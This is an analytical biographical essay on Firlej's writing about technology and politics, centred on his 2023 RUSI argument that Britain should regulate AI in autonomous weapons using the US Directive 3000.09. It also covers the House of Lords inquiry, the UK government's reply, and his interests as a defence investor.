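Firlej made his most direct proposal about military AI in a 2023 article for RUSI, where he urged Britain to regulate AI in autonomous weapons, using the American rules as a starting point. He had been writing about technology and politics for general readers since about 2015, but those earlier articles focus more on what leaders should understand than on what the law should require.

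### Technology and political leaders

In "The Impact of Technology on Foreign Affairs", written for the Foreign Policy Association, a US non-profit, Kluz and Firlej argued that technology weakens states without replacing them. Individuals such as Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets, can now affect negotiations between great powers, though geography and national interests still largely shape how countries behave. Their main example was a US-China summit on cyberattacks, which they thought showed that technology can bring states into constant confrontation without clear evidence of who is guilty.

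Firlej and Kluz also doubted that social media would necessarily spread democracy, because online platforms can breed extremism and authoritarian governments can turn the internet against activists. They thought the UN, NATO and the International Monetary Fund were too slow to oversee the "unregulated realms that technology has created". They proposed no rules for these realms, but wanted online platforms where governments could make decisions together, and leaders who understood technology. Firlej's website dates the article to 2016, but he and Kluz probably wrote it in late 2015, because they treat a speech of 2 October 2015 as recent. According to the author's note, Firlej had been an adviser and assistant to a secretary of state in the Polish prime minister's office.

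Kluz and Firlej wrote about leadership again in a World Economic Forum article in May 2016. They argued that a leader need not know how to code but must understand what automation, robotics and big data can do. They also argued that the EU's checks and balances made it harder for politicians to act decisively. Policymakers, they wrote, are always "one or two steps behind" because laws are meant to last while technology keeps changing. They did not want governments to give up on regulation, but suggested paying more attention to "the human factor", apparently meaning that technology does good or harm depending on how people use it.

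That is a thin account of regulation. Firlej had already written about a better answer in his 2012 paper on Hayek, in which a legislator who cannot foresee the details writes general rules and leaves the details to others. He doesn't consider this in the 2016 article, which is mostly optimistic. Its list of "fantastic things" that people choose to develop includes drones, alongside self-driving cars and the Apple Watch.

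Firlej wrote alone about the US presidential election for the Blavatnik School of Government that October. He said Hillary Clinton's team kept measuring and adjusting its website, emails and adverts, while Donald Trump's used social media to stir up anger and bring out people who had never voted. Both campaigns could target voters by the location of their phones. Firlej did not object to this and was more worried about security. Hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee, and he considered whether they could also manipulate voting machines a question of "vital national interest". He warned against using technology merely to play on voters' emotions, but his remedy was for politicians and voters to recognise the danger and support good uses of technology.

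### Europe, social investing and the courts

Firlej wrote the letter on AI in *Wspólny rynek jako wspólne zobowiązanie* ("The common market as a common commitment"), a collection of letters to the European Union's incoming leaders (Ambroziak, Arak and colleagues, 2019). According to the Polish Economic Institute's press release, *Challenges for the new European Commission* (2019), the collection argues that the EU should strengthen its single market by removing barriers to entry and keeping competition fair, and should avoid protectionism. The press release mentions AI only once, as an example of an investment that depends on a healthy single market and more innovation. The collection has 15 authors, so its general argument is weak evidence of what Firlej himself recommended on AI.

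His next press article, published in the Polish daily *Rzeczpospolita* on 30 June 2020, was about impact investing, which aims to do some social good as well as earn a return. Firlej translates the title as "Social Impact Investments after the Crisis?", and the crisis was presumably the pandemic. He also wrote about impact investing in Poland for an edited collection that year, shortly before Expeditions became a separate firm.

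At Surrey, he appeared in two episodes, each about 15 minutes long, of a podcast about AI for a general audience. The University of Surrey's *Surrey Speaks* (2024) lists both before an episode from May 2024. In "Will AI corrupt the justice system?" he discussed how courts and lawyers already use AI, the problems with AI-generated evidence, and safeguards against corruption. Such evidence could include a fabricated recording that a judge mistakes for a real one. The other episode was about autonomous weapons and the difference between human judgment and human control, which he had written about in 2020.

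### The case for British rules

Firlej wrote in *It is Time for the UK to Regulate AI Use* that the British government was exploring new rules on AI in weapons. He thought this gave it a chance to follow the United States, build a shared framework for allies and show moral leadership. The article appeared undated on the website of Newsbrief, a RUSI publication for members. It mentions the US Department of Defense's January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 and a House of Lords committee's call for evidence, issued that year and already closed, so Firlej wrote it in 2023, probably before the committee reported on 1 December.

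He called the American revision a move in the right direction because it finally dealt with the use of AI in autonomous weapons and set out a more detailed review before the military deploys them. He wanted Britain to use the revision as a starting point for its own rules.

Three years earlier, he and Taeihagh had been much more critical of the directive, partly because of its emergency waiver and its undefined level of human judgment. The 2023 revision explains part of the difference, because both of his reasons for praising it concern control by design, where the department had made real changes. But the revision kept the waiver and still didn't define the level of human judgment, so Firlej could welcome it without withdrawing most of his earlier criticism.

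The earlier paper examined what the American rules required, while his 2023 article was about what Britain should do. Britain had no comparable public directive on autonomous weapons. Flawed rules can still be a good starting point, but if British officials simply copied the American text, they would also copy the gaps he had found in it.

His advice is harder to reconcile with his research at Surrey on meaningful human control, a phrase that American officials have opposed and the British government uses. Following the United States on this point would have meant giving up the principle he was working on, or at least its name. It is also unclear how Britain could show moral leadership by following another country, unless he meant that Britain would lead the allies that had no rules yet.

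The American rules have also become less settled since he wrote. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, and if that update shortened testing, a British policy based on the 2023 text could be stricter than the American one. The two governments would then no longer share a framework unless Britain also relaxed its rules.

### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) summarises *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee's report of 1 December. The committee agreed with the government's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that the government had not met it in practice. It called for a working definition of autonomous weapons and for human control at every stage from design to deployment. It also wanted Britain to lead work on two international agreements, one prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with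 the laws of war and another keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Lords' definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon was close to the American one but covered only lethal force. On this point they wanted Britain to do roughly what the United States had done since 2012. The treaty they proposed went well beyond a framework for allies.

The UK government refused to adopt any definition. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives two main reasons. Campaigners might use an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which ministers considered a threat to British defence while Russia was at war in Ukraine. A definition based on what a weapon could do would also ignore the controls on how people use it, so a ban might still cover a system that its users had prevented from acting autonomously.

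The Pentagon has had a definition for years without banning these weapons, which is some evidence against the first worry. The second objection is stronger, and Firlej's own research partly supports it. He and Taeihagh had argued that asking what a person still does is more useful than deciding whether a machine is autonomous. But a government that wants special rules for autonomous weapons still has to say which weapons they cover.

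The UK Government agreed with much of what the committee wanted on human control. It promised meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, but said the type and timing of human involvement should depend on the circumstances. A fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. The Government agreed that operators need proper training and said it was exploring a system for licensing and regularly recertifying them. Lawyers could already repeat a British weapons review if an update materially changed the weapon.

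The British approach therefore already included some of what Firlej praised in the American policy. A directive like the American one would have added a public definition and a single public document setting out which autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials. These would have made it easier for Parliament, or a company designing a weapon, to see what the military requires. British ministers preferred to adapt existing procedures and promised further guidance from the Ministry of Defence.

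They also thought existing law was enough to prohibit irresponsible uses of AI, and worried that hostile states would support new restrictions while ignoring them in practice. The worry about hostile states could also apply to a framework for allies, which would not bind Russia or China. It is less convincing against rules on testing, since a weapon that behaves unpredictably can endanger the army using it. Britain had already co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in March 2023, so it did not oppose all joint rules.

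As far as public statements show, British policy in 2026 still relies on existing law and the Ministry of Defence's own guidance, without the kind of directive Firlej recommended. At an event reported by UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, Noah Sylvia of RUSI described Joint Service Publication 936 as the ministry's current ethical guidance on AI. This appears to be the guidance the government had promised. The Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records a parliamentary exchange of 30 June 2025 in which the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, replied that Britain would always comply with the relevant rules and the laws of war, but did not say whether the rules were adequate.

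Dear and Pacholska argue in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI* that no new laws or guiding principles are needed, because people remain responsible when they delegate lethal force to machines and the laws of war already regulate this. They are probably right that a commander can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. But the laws of war don't specify how a ministry should test software that learns, or how long an operator needs to veto an attack. Firlej's 2020 paper identified practical gaps of this kind, which a government could fill through policy without new international law.

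### His interest as an investor

When Firlej wrote for RUSI, he was also a partner in a fund that could gain or lose from the rules he was proposing. RUSI discloses this in his profile, which is linked from the article's web page. RUSI describes the fund there as investing in early-stage dual-use companies but doesn't name them.

It is hard to say which rules would suit him best. Weak rules could let his companies spend less on testing and sell sooner. With clear rules, they would know what to build, and a framework shared by several allies might let them sell the same product to several armies after meeting one set of requirements. Complicated rules could favour large contractors, which can afford more lawyers and test engineers. His advice fits an interest in clear rules better than in weak ones, since the British government was content to do without a directive. But an investor could still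 want a directive with clear requirements that are easy to meet.

His investments may also make him better informed. The 2020 paper relied on public documents, while an investor can ask a founder how a drone behaves when it loses its radio link, what testing costs and what military buyers demand. But he hears this mostly from people who want to sell weapons, and he may come to see delays as they do.

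The potential conflict of interest is larger now than it was in 2023. Expeditions has since raised a much bigger fund, backed weapons makers and taken money from BAE Systems, a company that British rules on autonomous weapons would directly affect. If Firlej wrote about those rules again, it would be better for him to disclose these interests in the article. Readers can't easily check his judgment of how much testing a small company can afford, though they can check what he writes about the directive against its published text.
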